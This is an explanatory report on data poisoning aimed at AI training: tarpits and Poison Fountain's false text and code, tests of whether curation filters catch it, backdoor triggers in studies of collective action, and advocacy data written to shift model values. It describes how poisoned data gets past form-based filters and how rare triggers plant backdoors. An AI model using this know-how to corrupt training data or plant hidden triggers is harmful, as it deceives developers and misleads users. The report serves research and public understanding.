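Nobody has counted how many artists post cloaked pictures or how many websites serve false text to crawlers. The most detailed evidence comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild*, in which Zhang and colleagues studied what Reddit users said about these tools and then traced the output of three of them. The team collected 931,640 posts from 25 communities, written between November 2022 and June 2026. Four communities discuss AI in general, and the other 21 exist to oppose AI, defend it or argue about it.

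### What people on Reddit say they do

A search for 62 terms related to known tools and tactics found 23,913 posts. A language model identified 3,312 of them that described a concrete action against AI, for instance by announcing a tool, recommending it or asking how to use it. Its classifications closely matched those of human readers on a sample of 378 posts. The search found nearly all the posts about cloaking and tarpits, but it missed most actions that involve no named tool, such as opting out of training.

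In the 21 communities devoted to the dispute, image cloaking was the most common action, with 564 of 1,678 posts. In the general communities, the most common action was detecting AI-written text, often related to schoolwork. Only 151 of the 3,312 posts (4.6 per cent) concerned data poisoning, and 59 of those came from Poison Fountain's own forum.

The 4.6 per cent figure depends on how one classifies Nightshade. The tool is designed to poison image generators, but the researchers counted most posts about it as image cloaking because it works by altering pictures. Counting every mention of Nightshade as poisoning would raise the share to as much as 19 per cent. Nightshade was the most mentioned tool, appearing in 465 posts, just ahead of Glaze with 446. Poison Fountain had 64 mentions and Nepenthes had eight.

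In the communities opposed to AI, 59 per cent of the posts about cloaking, poisoning and tarpits only discussed them, while 31 per cent recommended using one. Of 465 full discussions of nine tools, including the comments, 57 contained a claim that someone had used a tool, but nobody checked those claims. Poison Fountain's forum is a poor guide to the tool's popularity because its developer wrote more than half of the posts with a known author.

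In communities devoted to the dispute, 30.0 per cent of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4 per cent in general communities. But within the same community, people who posted about actions against AI were somewhat less likely than other members to post abuse. Many of their posts exchanged information about a tool.

These findings all come from Reddit. A website owner can install a tarpit without telling anyone, and many artists discuss their work elsewhere. The study is therefore better evidence of which tools opponents of AI talk about than of how many people use them.

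### From a web server to a public archive

Reddit users disagree about whether the false text and code ever reach a model. Of 43 discussions with testable claims about the tools' output, 11 included a claim that it passes the filters on training data, and 16 included a prediction that the filters remove it. To find out, Zhang and colleagues traced the output of Poison Fountain, Nepenthes and Iocaine from the web server towards a training set.

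They first checked how much of Poison Fountain's output is wrong. Three researchers read 322 of the documents it served in August 2026 and found at least one defect in 66.5 per cent of the code samples and 69.6 per cent of the texts. The most common defect was broken logic, and others included made-up functions and false statements. One text gave advice for Python 3.20, a version of the programming language that doesn't exist.

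A crawler must then fetch and store the page. AI companies don't publish what their crawlers collect, so the researchers turned to Common Crawl, a public web archive used to build several large training datasets. They identified eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving generated pages. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of them: 495 from the Nepenthes maze, 55 from a tarpit that a blogger had built and 14 from Poison Fountain. The total excludes another 4,353 documents that Common Crawl held from two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, because no Reddit post in the researchers' data had disclosed those sites.

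Each of these sites belongs to the developer of the tool it runs. The eight addresses included one independent Poison Fountain site, but Common Crawl had no record of it. The researchers therefore confirmed no case in which an ordinary website owner's poison reached the archive. Such cases may be rare or just hard to find. Poison Fountain writes a new document for every request, and each confirmed defect appeared only once in 2,000 documents, so searching for a known defect would not reveal where else the poison had spread.

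### Filters check form, not truth

Zhang and colleagues next ran the material through four publicly documented curation pipelines. For code they used the one behind StarCoder2, an open model that writes programs. The pipeline kept 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 per cent of ordinary GitHub files. Of the surviving samples that the researchers had checked by hand, 65.2 per cent were defective, so filtering had barely improved the code. StarCoder2's developers collected files from repositories rather than web pages, so the result applies only if somebody uploads the code to a public repository, a step that Slopinator automates.

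The results for text varied much more between pipelines:

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages based on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The pipelines discard most ordinary pages for not being in English, which is the only reason Poison Fountain's text seems to survive filtering more often. Among the pages that passed the language check, 33.2 per cent survived FineWeb's pipeline and 46.8 per cent survived C4's.

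When pipelines did remove Poison Fountain's text, 97 per cent of the removals came from one rule, that most words on a page must contain a letter. None were due to the errors in the text. Poison Fountain mostly imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the rule removed real documentation even more often.

In a small experiment, the researchers rebuilt the blogger's tarpit and filled it with meaningless text of the kind Nepenthes produces. FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9 per cent of the pages, but only 16.4 per cent when the paragraphs had no full stop at the end.

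These rules are meant to remove menus, spam and broken pages, and they must use little enough computation to run on an enormous number of documents. A program can count full stops or recognise English without understanding a page, but to notice a reversed condition in a piece of code, it would have to work out what the code was for. Some pipelines add a trained classifier that scores the quality of a page, but it can score inaccurate text highly because of its style. DCLM-baseline's classifier passed 42.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's texts and only 11.2 per cent of real English pages from the crawl.

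Commenters on Hacker News had suggested asking a language model to look for errors, but this worked only moderately well. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as the human readers. The best model agreed with the humans on 80 per cent of documents, but calling every document defective would have agreed with them on 68 per cent. The six were not the strongest models of 2026, which might do better at a higher cost.

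### One page in a training dataset

Finally, the researchers looked for the output in FineWeb, a finished dataset. Its released version covers web crawls up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so only one of the three disclosed addresses, the Nepenthes maze, could be in it. The researchers scanned two of the crawls, which together contributed more than 443 million documents, and found one page from the maze. The page's text is garbled, with phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch" and "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", but FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5 per cent confidence.

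The page's time stamp matches the archived copy to the second, so there is little doubt about where it came from. Finding one page is also consistent with the pipeline tests. FineWeb's pipeline kept 3 per cent of the maze pages that the researchers tested, and Common Crawl had captured 34 maze pages in the crawl that contained this one, so about one would be expected to remain.

Leading AI companies do not publish their filters. They may run code before training on it, check claims against other sources, or use filters no better than the public ones. A company can also refuse to crawl the addresses that the makers of these tools announce on Reddit, but this wouldn't catch poison that other website owners pass on from their own addresses. The public pipelines show that such material can get through, but not how much of it reaches commercial models' training data.

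### Why 250 documents is the wrong yardstick

Common Crawl stored 564 documents from three addresses, more than twice the 250 that planted a backdoor in every model in the 250-document study. But those 250 documents all taught the model one response to one trigger, as Anthropic explains in its summary, while Poison Fountain's scattered errors have no trigger or response in common.

In the review-scoring program described earlier, seven poisoned reviews with the same rare word raised that word's weight enough for the program to score an unfavourable review as favourable. If each of the seven contains a different rare word, each word's weight rises only once, to 0.2. An unfavourable review with one of those words then scores −0.8 and still counts as unfavourable. Adding 700 more poisoned reviews, each with its own rare word, would leave that score almost unchanged.

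The scattered reviews all pair unfavourable wording with a favourable label, and the clean reviews contradict that pairing. The combined effect of the scattered reviews therefore depends on their share of the data. Nightshade has a similar problem, because its makers found that the number of poisoned pictures had to grow with the number of clean pictures of the same subject.

Research on memorisation also suggests that an isolated error will have little effect. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of language models on the same data, except that one model in each pair also received added passages, invented biographies and test questions, repeated up to 256 times. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, models trained on the larger dataset memorised the added text less strongly. Models also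 forgot text by the end of training if it appeared only in the first quarter. Some test questions had a measurable effect after a single appearance in the smaller dataset. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, so a single appearance should have less effect on them.

People who want a model to adopt one falsehood tend to repeat it many times. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on one false fact each. They generated 10,000 documents for each fact, though fewer might have been enough. Poison Fountain instead uses thousands of falsehoods that appear once each.

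*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, an online essay, treats the 250-document result as one case among many and considers whether goals that are harder to train into a model need more poison, or poison that differs more from ordinary data. Nobody has established how much poison it takes to make a model generally unreliable, which is a different goal from making it produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

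### How much scattered error can a model tolerate?

Language models can be trained on data containing a lot of random noise with little loss in performance. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on web text mixed with random tokens. When noise made up 20 per cent of the data, the models' error in predicting clean text rose by only about 1 per cent, and their average score on four text-classification tests did not fall.

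One per cent of an 11-trillion-token training set is 110 billion tokens, or 110 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. Tarpits and Poison Fountain would need to get far more pages into training data to reach that share.

The result fits tarpit pages better than Poison Fountain. Ru and colleagues explain it by assuming that nonsense and real text never overlap, so learning one hardly affects learning the other. That assumption fails for a plausible program with one reversed condition, which overlaps almost completely with real programs.

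*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests plausible errors more closely. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random. In another, the wrong solutions to every problem of a given type applied the same false rule. Krestnikov then measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total for the correct solution and all the wrong ones that the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50 per cent.

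A model of 86 million parameters scored 59.0 per cent when trained with random errors, a modest preference for the truth, and 48.8 per cent when trained with the consistent false rule, which is no real preference. When the models had to write out solutions, the one trained with random errors got 52.8 per cent right and the one trained with the false rule got 35.5 per cent. The difference in preference persisted in models of up to 3 billion parameters, although the smallest models showed no preference for the truth, and correct answers were preferred to one false rule of another kind. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, but the experiment suggests that random errors mislead a model less effectively than a consistent false rule, even when they make up half the solutions.

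Fine-tuning can also work when the training data contains errors. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) used 4,618 worked solutions to mathematics problems to teach a model with 32 billion parameters to reason step by step. Solutions with correct answers raised its average score on four mathematics tests from 56.7 to 66.3 per cent. Solutions that all ended in wrong answers still raised it to 63.1 per cent. Replacing 70 per cent of the digits with random ones gave a score of 62.0 per cent, but replacing all of them reduced it to 2.7 per cent. The model had already learned arithmetic in pretraining and was mainly learning how to work through problems, so this is weak evidence about the effect of errors during pretraining.

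#### Reasons for doubt

Code may be more vulnerable than these results suggest. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo et al., 2025) notes that ordinary training data already contains a lot of buggy code. That makes a few thousand more errors less important, but it also shows that models do not simply average errors away. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that code models reproduced known bugs more often than the corrected versions, especially when the training data contained only the bug. Larger models were not reliably better. Poison Fountain could therefore do more harm in obscure areas of programming, where the training data has no correct version to offset its errors.

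Poison Fountain's errors may also have more in common than they seem to. Schneier, in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, quotes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century, for example by citing the telegraph as a major recent invention. The training examples had no trigger but shared a hidden pattern. If Poison Fountain's generator tends to make the same kinds of mistake, such as reversing conditions, a model might learn to make them too, even though no single error recurs.

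In the medical-misinformation study, falsehoods making up 0.001 per cent of the training data were enough to do damage. The attack was "selective", as NYU Langone puts it, and aimed at medical topics. The study is therefore evidence about concentrated falsehoods, though it is sometimes cited as proof that tiny amounts of bad text in general do damage.

*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, 2026) reviews 114 papers on how flaws in training data relate to flaws in generated programs. It still lists controlled studies that trace effects to their causes as a need for future research.

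### The missing experiment

Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the tools' output, and no published experiment appears to have done so. A convincing one would follow the paired design that Wei and colleagues used, with four versions of the same training set:

1. one with no added documents;
2. one with documents from Poison Fountain;
3. one with the same documents after someone has corrected the errors;
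4. one with the same number of errors, all of a single kind.

Comparing the second version with the third would separate the effect of the errors from the effect of adding more technical text. Comparing the second with the fourth would show how much coordination matters. The researchers would need to vary both the number of added documents and the size of the training set to find out whether the outcome depends on the documents' number or their share. They would also need to test the models again after fine-tuning, using new programming tasks and factual questions that the poisoned documents had not covered.

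This would show how much poisoned data a model can absorb, but not how much gets past a leading company's filters. A company could measure that by sending marked, harmless pages through the same websites and counting how many reached its training set. Outsiders could publish pages that repeat an invented fact and later ask the company's model about it with web search switched off. A correct answer would show that some of the pages had got through. A wrong answer could mean that the filters had removed them or that the model had seen them too rarely to remember the fact.

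## When can a group steer a model by changing its own data?

Poison Fountain's scattered errors hardly reinforce one another, but a group can have more influence if its members agree to make the same change to their data. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action. The members may not want to damage the model. Freelancers might want a job platform to rank them higher, and a band's fans might want a streaming service to recommend its new song. Both groups use the system themselves, so they need it to keep working.

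### Withholding, spoiling and redirecting data

Data leverage is the power people have over a technology company because its products depend on data they supply. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Data Leverage*, describe three ways to use it:

- In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data, for instance by leaving a platform or blocking trackers.
- In data poisoning, they contribute harmful data. Someone who hates pop music might leave a pop playlist running in an empty room, so that the service recommends pop to people with similar tastes.
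- In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor, for instance by switching to another search engine.

Each extra piece of data usually improves a model less than the one before. Losing a few users therefore barely affects a large company, while the same users' data can greatly improve a small rival's model. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) mentions a woman who stopped using the technology giants' services for six weeks. She struggled with basic tasks, and her absence had no effect on the companies.

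A small group can have a large effect by poisoning data, but Vincent and colleagues rate poisoning as the hardest of the three to carry out and the most doubtful legally and ethically. They call it "inherently deceptive", and it can make the service worse for other users. For example, a person who lies on a dating site protects their own privacy but makes other people's matches worse. If the company detects and deletes the false data, the group has achieved no more than it would have with a data strike.

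Most of the poisoning they describe makes a system less accurate. An exception is shilling, in which people steer a recommender towards promoting a particular product, though they do so by posting false ratings.

### A simulated strike by film fans

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes using ratings from the film site MovieLens. One dataset had one million ratings by 6,040 users, and the other had 20 million. They deleted the strikers' ratings and trained a standard recommender on the rest. The strikers could still use the site but got a general list ranked by average rating instead of personal recommendations.

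Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* reported that 30 per cent of Netflix users, then about 55 million people, could wreck the company's recommendations. In the study it covered, a 30 per cent strike removed 50.2 per cent of the benefit of personalisation in the smaller dataset, but only 37.0 per cent in the larger one, which is more like Netflix.

That benefit was small even before the strike. In the smaller dataset, the full recommender picked out 77.4 per cent of the films that users had rated highly, and the general list did 1.4 percentage points worse. The strike cut the score to 76.7 per cent. A boycott, in which the same share of users left the site altogether, cut it to 53.9 per cent, because every film a departed user would have liked counts as a miss. The researchers argue that even the small gap is worth a lot of money, since Netflix had reported that personalisation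 multiplied people's engagement with recommended titles by two to four.

Strikers lost all personalisation, which accounted for much of the damage. Users who did not strike lost 25.4 per cent of the benefit in the smaller dataset and 4.2 per cent in the larger one, where many others had similar tastes. Strikers could do more harm by concentrating on one kind of user. When half of the horror fans went on strike, the remaining horror fans were affected about seven times as much as everyone else, although their score fell by only 0.24 per cent.

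Vincent, Hecht and Sen considered 30 per cent participation realistic because surveys had found that 28 to 35 per cent of consumers had boycotted something or chosen a product for political reasons. But those people had acted at different times against different companies, and getting that many to join a single strike would be much harder.

### How rarity helps a small group

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large a group must be to teach a classifier a chosen association. In their model, a share α of the population follows a common strategy, and the firm trains on everyone's data:

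training data = α × (the group's altered data) + (1 − α) × (everyone else's data)

Suppose each person supplies a résumé with a label such as "web developer". The group chooses a signal, such as an unusual symbol, and a target label. Every member puts the symbol in their résumé and changes its label to the target. The group's success, S, is the chance that the trained model gives the target label to a random person's résumé once someone has added the symbol. Hardt and colleagues proved that

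S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × (((1 − ε) × Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)) × ξ

The fraction (1 − α) / α is the number of outsiders for each member. The signal's frequency, ξ, is the share of unaltered résumés that already contain it. The gap, Δ, is how far the target label trails the most common label on those résumés, in the worst case. If 60 per cent of them say "software developer" and 10 per cent say "web developer", the gap for "web developer" is 0.5. The last term, ε, is how far the firm's classifier falls short of the best possible one for its data.

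If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, 0.1 per cent of other people use its signal, the gap is 0.5 and the classifier is perfect, the bound is 1 − 99 × 0.5 × 0.001, or about 0.95. The group therefore succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time.

Such a small group can steer the classifier because few outsiders use its symbol. In a population of a million, all 10,000 members use the symbol with the target label, while only 990 of the 990,000 outsiders use it at all. Members therefore supply 91 per cent of the résumés with the symbol, and a classifier that picks the most common label for such résumés will pick the target label. The other 989,010 people don't affect this result, because their résumés don't show which label goes with the symbol. The guarantee stays below 100 per cent because résumés with the symbol differ in other ways, and outsiders could outnumber members among some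 kinds of résumé.

The guarantee soon disappears if the symbol is more common among outsiders. It falls to about 50 per cent if 1 per cent of outsiders use the symbol, and to 1 per cent if 2 per cent do. If only 0.01 per cent use it, a group of 0.1 per cent is enough to guarantee the original 95 per cent. The guarantee is a minimum, and a group may do better in practice.

In security terms, the symbol is a trigger and the association is a backdoor. Hardt and colleagues nevertheless call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because the members are pursuing legitimate interests that differ from the firm's. The model could still mislead an employer who trusts it, because it gives the label to anyone who uses the symbol, whatever their skills.

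### A dash in a résumé

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform, using 25,000 of them for training. A small language model tagged each résumé with up to ten software and IT skills. They inserted a small dash after every 20 words as the signal, a formatting symbol that the résumés did not otherwise use. They trained more than 2,000 models with different numbers of altered résumés.

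When the researchers changed both the text and the label, they controlled the model's output with well under 0.5 per cent of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. But a freelancer may have no say over the label, so the researchers also tested adding the dash only to résumés that already had the target label. They had to change about 10 per cent of these résumés, which was roughly 1 per cent of the whole dataset when the target was database administrator and 5 per cent when it was software developer. Even then, the model included the target among its tags but did not reliably rank it first.

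The second strategy worked much better after the researchers randomised some of the other labels. As the theory predicts, a signal has more influence when the rest of the résumé is weaker evidence. Both strategies also worked better on models that had trained for longer, so a firm that improves its model may make the model easier to steer. However, a platform could defeat this signal by stripping unusual symbols from résumés before training.

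A group also has to persuade people to join. Suppose membership costs each person c, and outsiders get a share γ of the benefit S. Joining then pays only if

S > c / (1 − γ)

If the cost is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, a self-interested person would join only once the group's success rate reaches 40 per cent. If outsiders get 90 per cent of the benefit, nobody gains by joining, however successful the group is. A visible dash has this problem because any freelancer can copy it once the model has learned it.

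### Planning ahead

A real group would not know the gap or the signal's frequency among outsiders, and its members may take a risk by altering their data. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, showed how members could pool their original data, estimate the missing quantities and calculate a minimum success rate before they act. The calculation allows for sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so a group a hundred times larger has a tenth of the error.

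In one simulation, a million users of a platform rated cars as excellent, good, average or poor. One group wanted the platform to rate certain SUVs as poor. It calculated that it would need about 10 per cent of users, but just under 5 per cent, or nearly 50,000 people, was enough in the simulation. A less ambitious group wanted any rating except "excellent". It used 2,000 members' data to find the most likely alternative rating for each kind of SUV, and succeeded with about 3 per cent of users.

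Gauthier and colleagues suggest that larger platforms may be more vulnerable, because the same percentage of users is a larger group, which can make better estimates. For the group that wants "poor" ratings, however, better estimates only make the forecast more precise and don't change what members do. The method also relies on members resembling other users. People who campaign against SUVs probably own fewer of them, so their pooled data would be a poor guide to what SUV owners think.

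### Fan clubs and rival groups

A group can steer a model without its members adding anything false. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), Baumann and Mendler-Dünner studied fans who each put one new song at a chosen place in their playlists and left the rest unchanged. The recommender learns from users' playlists which song should come next. The fans know nothing about the model's design.

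With as few as 60 playlists, the song's share of recommendations rose to up to 25 times its share of the training data. A song with 0.001 per cent of the training data could therefore get 0.025 per cent of recommendations. Other recommendations, including those to the fans, stayed largely the same. A later version, in the thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), reports up to 40 times more recommendations for groups with under 0.01 per cent of the training data. The experiments used an industry-scale model, but no real fans took part, and nobody had yet built the app that would coordinate them.

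More than one fan club can do this to the same model. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) tested pairs of groups on a text classifier and a recommender. Some groups helped each other by accident. In other cases, a group that succeeded almost every time alone saw its success rate drop to nearly 25 per cent when a second group was active. The résumé example shows one way this can happen. If 1 per cent of freelancers use the dash to mean "web developer" and 1.2 per cent use it to mean "database administrator", a classifier that follows the majority will link the dash to "database administrator".

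Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the theory to any number of groups and related each group's success to the groups' sizes and how closely their goals align. Their follow-up, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), lets a group calculate its minimum success rate with only partial knowledge of the other groups. The researchers checked these minimums on classifiers trained on synthetic and US census data.

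### Why the theory does not carry over to chatbots

Hardt and colleagues' bound assumes that the firm trains on whatever data people supply. Language model developers filter their data before training, and a group that recruits in public also shows them what to filter out. Developers later fine-tune the model, which may weaken what it learned from the group's data.

A developer can also respond by adding its own data. In the worked example, 990 outsiders used the symbol. If the firm adds about 9,000 ordinary résumés that contain it, the symbol's frequency rises to 1 per cent and the group's guarantee falls from 95 to about 50 per cent.

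The largest difference is that groups want to change how a chatbot answers everyday questions. A freelancer can put a dash in a résumé, but someone who wants chatbots to consider animal welfare cannot make every user type a secret symbol. The model would have to react to ordinary words such as "chicken" or "farm", which are far too common for the bound to guarantee any effect. The 250-document study doesn't show whether this would work, because its backdoor also relied on a rare trigger, so the question has to be tested by experiment.

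### Animal welfare on Wikipedia

Animal advocates have run some of the first such experiments. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group, have made 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia pages to add sourced information about animal welfare. Most developers of language models use Wikipedia for training. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) measured how these edits affected Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. Gnauck is a member of the volunteer group.

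The researchers used a method that estimates how much each training document changes a model's predictions. They ran it five times, with the documents in a different order each time. In every run, the ten documents with the most influence on questions about animal welfare were all the group's edits. For general questions, the edits ranked no higher than chance. Fine-tuning on the edits also made the model better at predicting other texts about animal welfare, reducing its perplexity on them by 32 per cent.

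These results show that a model learns about a subject from text on that subject, but they are weaker evidence that its values changed. The researchers compared the edits with random Wikipedia passages on other topics, so the edits' greater influence on questions about animals is unsurprising. A model can also get better at predicting a text just by learning its vocabulary.

Brazilek ran into this problem in later work with Dunn, *Assert, don't describe* (2026). They first used perplexity to compare styles of writing about animals, and moral language seemed to have a strong effect. The effect disappeared once both sets of passages had the same number of words about animal welfare. They then switched to measuring which of two opposing answers a model assigned a higher probability.

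A series of 200 fine-tuning runs on two small models compared passages that differed in only one feature of style. Each run used just 100 short passages. Compared with passages that lacked the feature, those with moral vocabulary, vivid descriptions of harm or storytelling moved both models towards answers that favoured animals, while those with hedging or concrete physical description moved them away. Most styles left one of the models less favourable to animals than before fine-tuning, perhaps because the training material was so narrow.

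Brazilek and Dunn advise advocates to assert a moral position rather than describe a scene neutrally, and they name Wikipedia edits among the texts that models learn from. Wikipedia requires a neutral point of view, so an editor who followed this advice there would break its rules. The two studies also differ on what works. In the Wikipedia study, according to Brazilek and Dunn, concrete descriptions of companies' commitments had more influence than scorecards that judged the companies.

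None of this shows that the edits changed a commercial chatbot. The researchers trained small models directly on the material, whereas a commercial developer mixes it with trillions of other words.

### Stories and reports for future models

Other advocates write new material for models. Brazilek works at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a small research organisation that wants AI systems to consider the welfare of animals and possible digital minds. For *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Brazilek and Tidmarsh had an AI model write about 3,000 documents linking concern for animals with good results. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on these documents scored 77 per cent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare marked by another AI model, while a version trained on questions and answers about animals scored 40 per cent. The comparison was uneven because the first version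 was trained on about 27 times as much relevant text.

The gain did not last. After fine-tuning on 2,500 unrelated examples, the scores were 48 and 42 per cent. After 5,000, they were practically equal, at about 52 per cent. CaML nevertheless says in its funding appeal, *Compassion in Machine Learning*, that its improvements persist through typical fine-tuning.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study by Geodesic Research, had a more durable result. The researchers increased the amount of text about well-behaved AI in a model's pretraining data. The share of misaligned answers fell from 45 to 9 per cent, and the effect persisted through later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think the order of training may explain the difference, since they added their documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Text that a developer collects from the web normally enters during pretraining,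 as in the Geodesic study. But an outsider cannot decide how much of it the model will see, as the Geodesic researchers did.

Aaron Silverbook has tried to supply such text in bulk. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, a funding proposal, Silverbook guessed that about 70 per cent of fiction about AI shows it misbehaving, and that a few thousand dollars could double the amount that shows it behaving well. The project produced 5,000 AI-written novels. Silverbook explains in *Silicon Morality Plays* that many of them retell old plots, such as *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion.

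Silverbook then produced half a billion tokens of stories about benevolent angelic beings. The idea was to train a model on the stories and tell it that it was one of these beings, so that it would not identify with the villainous AI of older fiction. According to *Special Persona Training*, Geodesic's first test had "mildly positive results".

### Poisoning, advocacy or publishing?

If data poisoning means deliberately adding training data to change a model, then all material written to influence models is poisoning, even if every word is true. Silverbook seems to have accepted the term, since the funding page's URL contains the words "poison training corpuses". Vincent and colleagues define poisoning more narrowly, as contributing inaccurate or harmful data. By their definition, a sourced Wikipedia edit is closer to conscious data contribution, except that the data goes to the companies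 the group wants to influence instead of their competitors.

These projects differ from ordinary publishing in their purpose. A volunteer who improves an article for human readers is publishing, even if a model later learns from it. *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a summary of the Wikipedia study, presents the same kind of edit as a method for advocacy organisations. A well-sourced edit still benefits readers whatever the editor's purpose, which is a good reason to call it advocacy. Five thousand machine-written novels, by contrast, have much less value if no model trains on them.

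Accuracy matters more than the label. The program that generated CaML's documents picked institutions at random from a list of 50 and credited them with findings from a template. One version began with "recent Berkeley research" that had supposedly shown AI systems developing empathy for non-human beings. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found such appeals to authority especially effective. The documents mislead nobody in an experiment, because the researchers know what the model is learning. If a crawler collected them as genuine reports, they would be false data in the ordinary sense, however kind the intention. Silverbook's novels do not raise this problem, because they are presented as fiction.

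Another test is whether the people behind the material are open about it. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians work under a name that states their cause. By contrast, Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) describes a communications firm that secretly paid an editor to improve its clients' pages. Such edits can deceive readers about who chose the facts, even if the facts are accurate. The same tests apply to marketing aimed at chatbots. An honest product page under the company's own name would pass them.

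Advocates can also ask developers directly to train on their data. CaML and the group Sentient Futures run a website where anyone can generate stories about AI that protects animals, with $5,000 in prizes. In *Make the future non-human beings deserve*, they say they will offer the collection to AI companies and call their goal "transparent and collaborative". A company that knowingly accepts the stories is choosing its own training data, so this is not an attack. CaML's *What Others Say* quotes an unnamed employee of a leading AI company who expects some companies to adopt the method if it works, but this doesn't show that any has.

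A group that asks a company to train on its data can steer the model only in ways the company will accept. *AI data gaps could lead to ongoing animal suffering* warns that no company would use data that made its model refuse to give a beef recipe and tell the user to go vegan. Advocates who publish on the open web don't need a company's approval, but they usually can't find out whether its filters kept their work.

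## Has poisoning changed what AI developers do?

There is no public evidence that any AI developer has changed its policy because artists, website owners or activists poisoned its data. Since 2023 the largest developers have made it easier to opt out of training, bought licences and, in one case, paid a large sum to settle a lawsuit. Litigation, regulation and the blocking of crawlers explain these changes better than poisoning does.

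Poisoning could put pressure on developers by damaging their models or by making web data more expensive to clean. It could also persuade them to offer data owners better terms, or attract publicity that influences courts and lawmakers. Some effects might stay hidden, because a company that admitted poisoning had worked would encourage more of it.

### What developers have said

Developers have said very little about poisoning. In November 2023, shortly before Nightshade's release, the US broadcaster NPR asked Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI about tools that disrupt training, but none of them commented, according to Michigan Public's *New tools help artists fight AI by directly disrupting the systems*. Yacine Jernite of the model-sharing site Hugging Face called the tools "very much a positive development" because they let artists express whether they consent. Jernite also said that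 some artists had asked for models trained on their work to be removed, and that the models' makers usually agreed.

MIT Technology Review later approached the makers of DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and only OpenAI replied, according to 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"*. Its spokesperson did not discuss data poisoning directly, but said the company was always looking for ways to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse". 80 Level, a website for digital artists, took this as a sign that Glaze and Nightshade work. The statement doesn't establish that, because a company may guard against poisoning before it does any damage, and the word "abuse" shows only that OpenAI disapproves.

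### Damage to models

Ben Zhao, who leads the team behind Nightshade, told NPR he hoped the tool would pollute future models so badly that companies would have to return to old versions or stop using artists' work. Damage on that scale might have shown up as a withdrawn model, a recalled dataset or a leading image generator that drew cats when asked for dogs, but no such case has come to light.

The most visible damage to a live product was DuckDuckGo's false report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The company corrected the report, but this is little evidence of what AI developers do. DuckDuckGo's AI features run on models from other companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, according to *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026). The error came from a search result, so correcting it did not require retraining a model. It also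 embarrassed DuckDuckGo while the company was courting opponents of AI with a browser extension, launched earlier that month, that it advertised as "No AI" search.

### The cost of crawling and cleaning

A large developer's crawler can get stuck in a large network of linked pages. John Levine, who wrote *The Internet for Dummies*, built a network of billions of linked single-page websites as an experiment. OpenAI's training crawler requested pages from it 3 million times in one day, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Training Bot Crawls 'World's Lamest Content Farm' 3 Million Times*. That is equal to 0.006 per cent of the 50 billion daily requests from AI crawlers that Cloudflare reported in March 2025. Developers can also improve their crawlers. The United Nations University warns that tarpits may not hold more sophisticated crawlers, such as OpenAI's.

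The leading AI companies don't publish details that would show whether poisoning has raised their data-cleaning costs, such as budgets, new filters built because of protest tools, or decisions to stop collecting from sites where artists post. They already filter all their web data, so a few thousand poisoned pages probably add little to the cost.

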